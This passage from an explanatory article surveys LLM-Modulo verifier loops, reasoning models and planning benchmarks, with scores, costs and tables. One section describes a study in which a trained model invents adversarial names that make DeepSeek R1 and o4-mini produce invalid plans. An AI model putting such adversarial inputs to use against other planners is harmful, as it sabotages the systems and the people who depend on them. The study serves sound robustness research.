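Feedback did much better on TravelPlanner and slightly worse on the other two tasks. Lee and colleagues suspect the reason is that TravelPlanner's commonsense rules aren't in the request, so the model can learn them only from feedback. If they are right, backprompts are more useful when they give the model new information about the problem than when they point out a mistake in applying rules it already has. Putting the rules in the first prompt might then provide some of the benefit on TravelPlanner more easily.

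### Changes to the loop

Gundawar and colleagues also varied the loop. The most useful change for travel planning was to have the meta-controller remove a room from the data in later prompts once a critic had rejected it for its type, house rules or minimum stay. GPT-4o's score on TravelPlanner rose from 21.1% to 36.1%, while GPT-4o-mini's rose only from 12.2% to 12.7%. The basic loop that scored 21.1% here scored 23.9% in the main results, so differences of two or three points may be noise, but GPT-4o's 15-point gain is much larger than that.

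This gives LLM-Modulo a record of what it has ruled out, somewhat like the one in a SAT solver. It can also delete options that would work in other plans. For example, a room with a three-night minimum is wrong for a two-night stop, but it could suit a plan with a longer stay in that city.

The other experiments used GPT-4o-mini on calendars, where the basic loop solved 61.6%:

- Asking for several candidates in each round, and following up each of them, raised the score to 87.4%. This takes many more calls to the model, so it isn't a like-for-like comparison.
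- Adding "Think step-by-step" to the prompt raised it to 68.5%.
- Naming only the first fault worked about as well as listing them all. A plain "this time doesn't work" did consistently worse than full feedback.
- Showing the model its earlier wrong answers helped, with little further gain beyond ten of them. Adding the critics' comments on those answers made no significant difference.

Calendar scheduling is an odd task for studying feedback. A half-hour meeting that begins on the hour or half-hour between 9:00 and 17:00 has only 16 possible starting times, and a short program could try them all. Lee and colleagues left calendar scheduling out of their own tests for this reason. With so few options, much of the benefit of feedback comes from remembering which times have failed, and that benefit may not carry over to planning a week's travel.

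### What "guaranteed correct" means here

Gundawar and colleagues say that every plan the system outputs is guaranteed correct. But they took their critics from the benchmarks' own grading code, so on TravelPlanner "correct" means that the plan passes the grader. This fairly tests whether a model can use good critics, but not whether someone could write them for a new domain.

The guarantee is weaker for meeting scheduling. The benchmark asks for a schedule that includes as many friends as possible, but the critics check only the format and whether each meeting is possible. A schedule with a single possible meeting would pass, so an accepted schedule is feasible but not necessarily the best.

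Natural Plan's grader can also reject correct answers, because it compares each answer with one reference solution and some calendar problems have several valid times. Gundawar and colleagues changed the grading to accept any valid time, so their calendar scores aren't directly comparable with those of Zheng and colleagues.

The guarantee also does not cover requests that the loop fails to solve. On TravelPlanner, the loop failed on about three quarters of requests with both GPT-4o and Claude, and a user would get no plan for these. The May study lists a "delivery rate" of 100% for GPT-4-Turbo next to its 20.6% pass rate, so it evidently counts final plans that the critics had rejected. A real system would have to withhold those plans to keep its guarantee.

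### Translating the request for a solver

Another method did far better on the same benchmark. In *Large Language Models Can Solve Real-World Planning Rigorously with Formal Verification Tools*, Hao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had a language model turn each request into steps for setting up the problem, then turn each step into code. The code passes the constraints to Z3, a solver for SAT Modulo Theories, which searches for a plan that satisfies them all. With Claude 3 Opus, the system solved 93.3% of the validation requests and 93.9% of the 1,000 test requests. With GPT-4 and an extra step that summarised the request in a fixed format, it solved 98.9% and 97.0%.

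The researchers had to prepare three worked examples, each divided into nine parts, with handwritten code for almost every kind of step. They also tuned the prompts on TravelPlanner's training requests. This probably takes at least as much work as writing critics, though not obviously more, and like writing critics, it has to be done only once per domain. The solver took 38 seconds on average for the validation requests it solved, and 1.3% of all requests hit the 30-minute limit.

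Unlike LLM-Modulo, the solver can also prove that a request is impossible and identify the conflicting constraints, so the model can suggest a bigger budget or another destination. But the solver's guarantee covers only the translated problem. With Claude 3 Opus, the system delivered plans for about 173 of the 180 validation requests, and about five of those plans were wrong. LLM-Modulo's critics would have caught them, and a developer could run the same critics on a solver's output.

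TravelPlanner suits solvers because its requests are clearly specified. *TripScore* (Qu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) reports that in a month of requests to a travel-planning service, only 22% of users filled in a detailed list of constraints. Another 39% gave just a destination and a duration, and 38% wrote free-form requests. On the free-form requests, a solver-based method using GPT-5.4 produced an acceptably formatted plan only 1.8% of the time, mainly because it treated vague wishes as strict requirements. LLM-Modulo with GPT-5.4 got the highest quality score of any method tested, 3.13 compared with 1.81 for a single answer.

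This is good evidence for Kambhampati's argument that a language model can attempt requests that don't fit a solver's formal language. But the loop took 107 seconds per request, compared with 28 seconds for a single answer. Trip.com Group, the company behind the study, instead adopted a small model it had trained with the benchmark's rule-based checks as the reward. That model scored 2.20 in 14 seconds.

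### Scores since 2024

By January 2025, Lee and colleagues had practically solved TravelPlanner with a method called Mind Evolution, which keeps a population of candidate plans. An evaluator scores each plan and describes its faults, and the model combines and revises the better ones for up to ten generations. Gemini 1.5 Flash solved 95.6% of the validation requests, with an average of 174 model calls and a cost of 29 cents per request. The larger Gemini 1.5 Pro then solved the rest. Removing the evaluator's written feedback lowered the success rate of one version of the method from 91.1% to 76.1%.

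Together, the two models solved 99.9% of TravelPlanner's test requests, 99.6% of the trip-planning test problems and 98.2% of the meeting-planning ones. Mind Evolution uses a similar idea to LLM-Modulo, so the low scores of 2024 were due more to the small budget and simple design of those loops than to a limit of the idea.

Later systems have achieved high scores without generating hundreds of candidates. *TriFlow* (2025) divides the work into retrieval, planning and a final checking stage with at most eight rounds of refinement. With GPT-4o, it solved 91.1% of the validation requests, compared with 23.9% for the same model in the basic loop. *AutoRefine* (2026), which equips a model with reusable skills, rules and subagents, solved 80.6% of 180 TravelPlanner requests.

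Newer travel benchmarks are harder. In *TREK* (July 2026), the best model, GPT-5.6, produced a fully acceptable plan for 46.2% of 533 solvable requests. Of its plans, 86% were physically possible and 95% had no invented details, but only 51% met all of the traveller's stated and unstated needs, and unstated needs are the hardest kind to write a critic for.

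## September 2024 to 2026: reasoning models and the changing place of the verifier

LLM-Modulo began from the premise that a language model on its own gets most plans wrong. This became much less true in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview, the first large reasoning model (LRM). An LRM is a language model trained, by rewarding successful answers, to write a long intermediate text before it answers.

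### o1-preview on the planning tests

The Arizona State group had results within a week. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024), Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati reported that o1-preview solved 587 of PlanBench's 600 Blocksworld problems (97.8%), compared with 62.6% for the best ordinary language model. On Mystery Blocksworld, where no earlier model had reached 5%, o1-preview solved 317 problems (52.8%). o1-preview still solved 37.3% when the group used random strings as names.

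This did not fit well with the theory that language models plan by "approximate retrieval". The main evidence for that theory had been that earlier models' performance collapsed when the names in a problem were changed, but o1-preview got worse without collapsing. Valmeekam and colleagues kept the term for the older models and said that OpenAI seemed to have trained o1 to be an "approximate reasoner". OpenAI kept the design secret, so the researchers could only guess at how it worked. They thought o1 might have learned which steps of intermediate text tend to lead to right answers, much as the Go program AlphaGo learned which moves tend to win.

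Larger problems were still difficult for o1-preview, which solved 23.6% of 110 Blocksworld problems with 6 to 20 blocks, whose shortest solutions take 20 to 40 steps. Most of the problems it solved needed fewer than 28 steps. Of 100 impossible problems, it identified 27 as impossible, returned an empty plan for 19 and wrote full plans for the other 54, which a verifier would have rejected.

Then there was the price. A hundred problems cost $42.12 with o1-preview and $0.65 with GPT-4o, while the solver Fast Downward solved all 600 on a personal computer in about a quarter of a second each. The comparison with solvers has held up better than the one with GPT-4o. Within months, DeepSeek's open model R1 scored 97% on Blocksworld and 42.6% on the Mystery version for $2.07 per hundred problems, according to Kambhampati, Stechly and Valmeekam (2025), in *(How) Do Reasoning Models Reason?*

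### o1-preview inside the loop

In *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, a longer study from October 2024, the group used o1-preview as the generator in its loop and called the combination LRM-Modulo. One of the new tasks was Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares and one wrong push can make it unsolvable.

| Problems solved by o1-preview | Alone | In the loop |
|---|---|---|
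| Blocksworld, 20 to 40 steps | 23.6% | 98.2% |
| Sokoban | 12.7% | 43.6% |
| Graph colouring, hard problems | 64% | 94% |
| TravelPlanner | 10% | 65% |
| Trips to ten cities | 4% | 15.5% |

The Blocksworld result is the group's best evidence that feedback does more than allow extra guesses. By the retry formula, seven attempts without feedback at 23.6% each could solve at most about 85% of the problems, while the loop solved 98.2% within seven rounds. Even if o1-preview's true success rate were 32%, about as high as a sample of 110 allows, the limit would be 93%. Actual retries would also fall well short of the limit, because o1-preview's successes were concentrated on the shorter problems. Part of the benefit may come from the fresh allowance of intermediate text in each round, which the model could use to repair a nearly finished plan instead of starting again.

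The travel results suggest that a reasoning model also makes better use of feedback. Alone, o1-preview scored barely higher than GPT-4o on TravelPlanner (10% versus 8.3%). In the LLM-Modulo loop, it reached 65% and GPT-4o reached 24%. On ten-city trips, o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both started at 4%, but Claude reached only 7.5% in the loop.

The loop raised the cost from $52 to $139 for the long Blocksworld problems and from $68 to $432 for travel planning. But the cost per solved problem fell by about a third in Blocksworld and hardly changed for travel planning. A user of o1-preview alone would also need some way to tell which 10% of the travel plans work.

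In the group's calendar scheduling tests, GPT-4o-mini in the LLM-Modulo loop solved 97% of the problems for $2.48, while the reasoning model o1-mini alone solved 94% for $2.70. The journal version of the study, *A Systematic Evaluation of the Planning and Scheduling Abilities* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2025), adds an evaluation of R1 and concludes that other ways of using computation can match o1 at the same price. Calendar scheduling favors the loop because there are so few times to try, so there is little reason to expect the same result on Sokoban.

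### Verifiers in training

DeepSeek published its method for training R1, so researchers had less to guess. It trained the model on questions whose answers a program can check. The model generated several attempts at each question, the program scored only the final answers, and training then made the successful attempts more likely. DeepSeek repeated this process many times.

Kambhampati and colleagues describe this as "train time LLM-Modulo", in which the verifier's verdict changes the model itself and not just the next prompt. In their terms, training partly compiles the verifier's signal into the generator. The original model must still get at least one of its attempts right, or there is nothing to reward.

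After training, the verifier is gone. DeepSeek deploys R1 without any check on its answers, and this is why the method raises accuracy without guaranteeing any particular answer. Write $V(q,x)=1$ if the verifier accepts answer $x$ to problem $q$, and let $\pi_\theta$ be the model with parameters $\theta$. Training adjusts $\theta$ to increase

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\Big[\Pr_{x\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid q)}\big(V(q,x)=1\big)\Big],$$

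which is an average over the training problems. A user has one problem, perhaps a longer or stranger one than any in training, and a high average doesn't settle whether $V(q,x)=1$ for that problem and that answer. The loop computes $V(q,x)$ and withholds the answer if it isn't 1. R1 got 18 of the 600 Blocksworld problems wrong, and nothing in its output separates those plans reliably from the 582 good ones. Kambhampati and colleagues therefore recommend reasoning models as better generators for LLM-Modulo.

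The published method also brought Kambhampati most of the way back to explaining the models' answers as retrieval. He told Quanta Magazine in July 2026, for *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, that he sees "no extra magic" in R1, since it has the same architecture as an ordinary language model and also produces its answers one token at a time. His working hypothesis is that reasoning models do something between pattern matching and reasoning, closer to pattern matching. On this view, the intermediate text makes a good answer more likely whether or not it is a valid argument, much as mumbling can jog a person's memory.

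Some evidence supports the claim about intermediate text. Kambhampati's lab found in 2025 that a model trained on incorrect or irrelevant intermediate text scored no lower on a formal reasoning task than one trained on correct text. Models trained only on correct text still sometimes wrote invalid steps on the way to a right answer. These were small models on narrow tasks, and the finding may not apply to the largest ones. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that the company's model "is reasoning like a human would". He also dismissed a well-known Apple study that found reasoning models failing on longer puzzles, saying the failure came from a training quirk absent since GPT-5.5.

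Even if Kambhampati is right about the intermediate text, the answers don't necessarily come from retrieval. A model could work through a problem in its internal computations and write a poor account of it, so performance on unfamiliar problems is a better test of retrieval than the intermediate text.

### How well newer models plan alone

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) ran the most demanding such test in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, which they have since updated with newer models. They generated 360 new tasks in eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. The Blocksworld tasks have up to 477 blocks, compared with at most five in PlanBench's main set. Each model received the PDDL files, two worked examples from other domains and a list of common mistakes, and had no tools. VAL checked every plan. The solvers had 30 minutes per task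 on one processor core.

| Tasks solved, out of 360 | Ordinary names | Random strings as names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (best solver) | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 (not a reasoning model) | 20 | 0 |

So the claim in the 2024 position paper's title, "LLMs can't plan", is no longer true of the best models. Google and OpenAI have released stronger models since these scores were measured, so the scores are a lower limit on what is now possible.

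Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 14 fewer tasks when the names were random. Its intermediate text shows that it often recognised four of the domains, including Blocksworld and Sokoban, from their structure alone, so memory may have helped there. But it never recognised the other four, and it lost only seven tasks in those, the same number as in the domains it recognised. This is hard to explain by retrieval as the group meant it in 2023. It is consistent with Kambhampati's later version, in which the model stitches together general problem-solving patterns stored during training, but that version is much harder to distinguish from reasoning.

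Gemini 3.1 Pro, planning without help, still failed on 115 tasks. In Rovers, a domain about planetary exploration, it solved 16 tasks and the best solver solved 31. The solvers also need only a fraction of the hardware. Corrêa and colleagues note that language models guarantee neither soundness nor completeness, and discard every plan that VAL rejects. Their set-up is in effect LLM-Modulo with a single round, although they don't present it that way.

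Two other studies from 2026 found worse results with weaker models. *SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) reduced Sokoban to a straight corridor with one box, so that the only difficulty is the number of moves. DeepSeek R1, GPT-5-mini and GPT-oss-120B all did worse once the solution took more than about 25 moves, mostly because they miscounted the corridor's length. If a model has a small chance $p$ of making an error at each of $\ell$ positions, its chance of getting the whole corridor right is roughly $(1-p)^{\ell}$, which shrinks quickly as $\ell$ grows. This is a real weakness in a planner, but it lies in counting rows of identical characters, and none of the three models was the strongest available.

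Obadinma and Zhu (2026), in *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, extended the disguised blocks test. They trained a small language model to invent names that make a reasoning model's plans fail, instead of picking names by hand or at random. They tested the names mainly on a May 2025 version of DeepSeek R1 and on OpenAI's o4-mini, in Blocksworld and two simple grid worlds. In one grid world the agent has to reach an object, and in the other it has to fetch a key and unlock a door. They also tested a loop with a verifier, limited to three rounds.

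| Valid plans | Ordinary names | Hostile names | Hostile names, loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, Blocksworld | 89% | 33% | 76% |
| R1, reach an object | 97% | 29% | 74% |
| R1, unlock a door | 83% | 14% | 27% |
| o4-mini, Blocksworld | 92% | 40% | 44% |
| o4-mini, reach an object | 100% | 60% | 76% |
| o4-mini, unlock a door | 93% | 16% | 32% |

The loop helped every time, but only R1's first two results beat the limit for three tries without feedback (70% and 64%). For o4-mini in Blocksworld, the loop reached 44%, below the limit of 78%. Feedback that uses the same confusing names may be of little use to a model already confused by them.

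When Obadinma and Zhu asked R1 to translate the hostile names, it could usually work out what they meant, and it then planned well with its own translation. GPT-4 had gained very little from a translation that the researchers wrote for it. R1 evidently had the ability to solve these problems but often didn't use it, which is a different failing from the one Kambhampati's group diagnosed in 2023. No one has published a test of these names on the strongest models of late 2026.

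### Checks during the reasoning

LLM-Modulo checks finished plans, which is too late for an agent, a system in which the model acts as it goes along, because some actions can't be undone. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) tested four models, including the small and now old Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, on 50 tasks. The best set-up solved 78% of the solvable tasks when it could submit a complete plan. When agents had to act step by step, and one impossible action ended the attempt, none solved more than 40%. Most failures were impossible actions, which a verifier could have blocked beforehand.

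*interwhen* (Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026), which Kambhampati co-authored, describes a system that checks a model's output while the model is still writing. The paper calls this approach "LLM-Process-Modulo" and contrasts it with LLM-Modulo. As the model writes, a copy of it periodically reads the text so far and extracts what the verifiers need, such as the moves made in a maze. If a verifier finds a violation, the system deletes everything written after that point, inserts the criticism and lets the model continue. After five corrections, it stops and outputs "No solution". It also holds back any action that would change a database until the verifiers have passed it.

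With the same verifiers and up to four attempts, the model solved 97.9% of mazes when the verifiers ran during its reasoning, compared with 88.8% when they checked only its answer. On a coding benchmark, the scores were 76.5% and 64.0%, respectively. Early checks keep the model from building on a mistake and sometimes save tokens.

This seems to conflict with Kambhampati's view that the intermediate text needn't mean anything, but the two are compatible if the system treats the text as a draft answer to be corrected and doesn't assume that it explains how the model reached its answer. The system also asks a copy of the model for the current state and doesn't judge the argument. But its guarantee now depends on that copy extracting the state correctly. Bhat and colleagues found errors in only 0.04% of maze states, but a guarantee that depends on a language model is still weaker than one that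 depends on VAL.

In the agent experiments, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the critics by turning a telecom company's written rules into verifier code. This raised the success rate of the open model Qwen3-30B on customer-service tasks from 32% to 42%. The score reached 71% only after the researchers studied some of the agent's runs and added rules that the document lacked or had wrong. For example, the document allowed "at most 2GB" of extra data where the task required exactly 2GB. Adding checks derived from each customer's request raised the score to 88%. Verification worked very well once the verifiers contained the right rules, and more than half of the improvement came from finding those rules. Stronger models gain less from this approach, which raised GPT-5.4's score on a travel-booking benchmark from 55.0% to 57.7%.

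### Solvers and proof checkers

Some researchers now use the name LLM-Modulo for systems that work differently. In the second half of *SokoBench*, the model describes the corridor in PDDL, a parser checks the description, and a solver such as Fast Downward finds the plan. Monti and colleagues call this LLM-Modulo, citing a 2023 study by Kambhampati's group. But in that study GPT-4 wrote the plans and the solver repaired them. The language model in *SokoBench* only translates, which is the role that the 2024 position paper called too modest.

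The gains were small, even though GPT-5-mini made only seven syntax errors in 320 runs. In most failures, the model wrote a well-formed description of a corridor but got its length wrong, and the solver then correctly solved the wrong problem. The setup lacked a critic that replayed the moves on the original map, which would have caught all of these errors.

Translation can also work well on very large problems. In *Language Model Planners do not Scale, but do Formalizers?* (2026), some models that wrote programs for a solver kept perfect accuracy in Blocksworld with up to $10^{165}$ possible states, far beyond the sizes at which models planning directly broke down. *EvoPlan* (2026), a robot planning system, stays closer to the original idea by using the language model only to propose and repair plans. With Qwen3-32B, a fairly small model, direct planning solved no Mystery Blocksworld problems.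 EvoPlan solved many, but it passed the 70% solved by a rival solver-based method only when the model was allowed to generate more intermediate text.

The best-known systems of this form are in mathematics. Kambhampati told Quanta Magazine that one reason the best reasoning models work is that ordinary software often surrounds them, guiding and verifying their output. The magazine's examples are coding agents and Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus, which relies on the proof checker Lean. AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's successor to FunSearch, also fits the description, as does the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with the company's model Claude and released it in Lean in November 2026, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous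 problem* (2026). The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Lean acts as a hard critic there, and a person only has to confirm that the theorem stated in Lean is the right one. Grouping AlphaEvolve and the Riemann proof with LLM-Modulo compares their structure and doesn't imply that either borrowed from it.

OpenAI took a different approach to the unit distance problem, a famous open question in geometry. One of its general-purpose reasoning models solved the problem in May 2026, producing the proof in one attempt without a critic prompting it to try again. When the magazine asked whether Lean had verified the model's results along the way, Bubeck replied that humans don't use Lean when they reason. Anyone who wants to rely on such a proof still has to check it, but they can do so after the model has finished.
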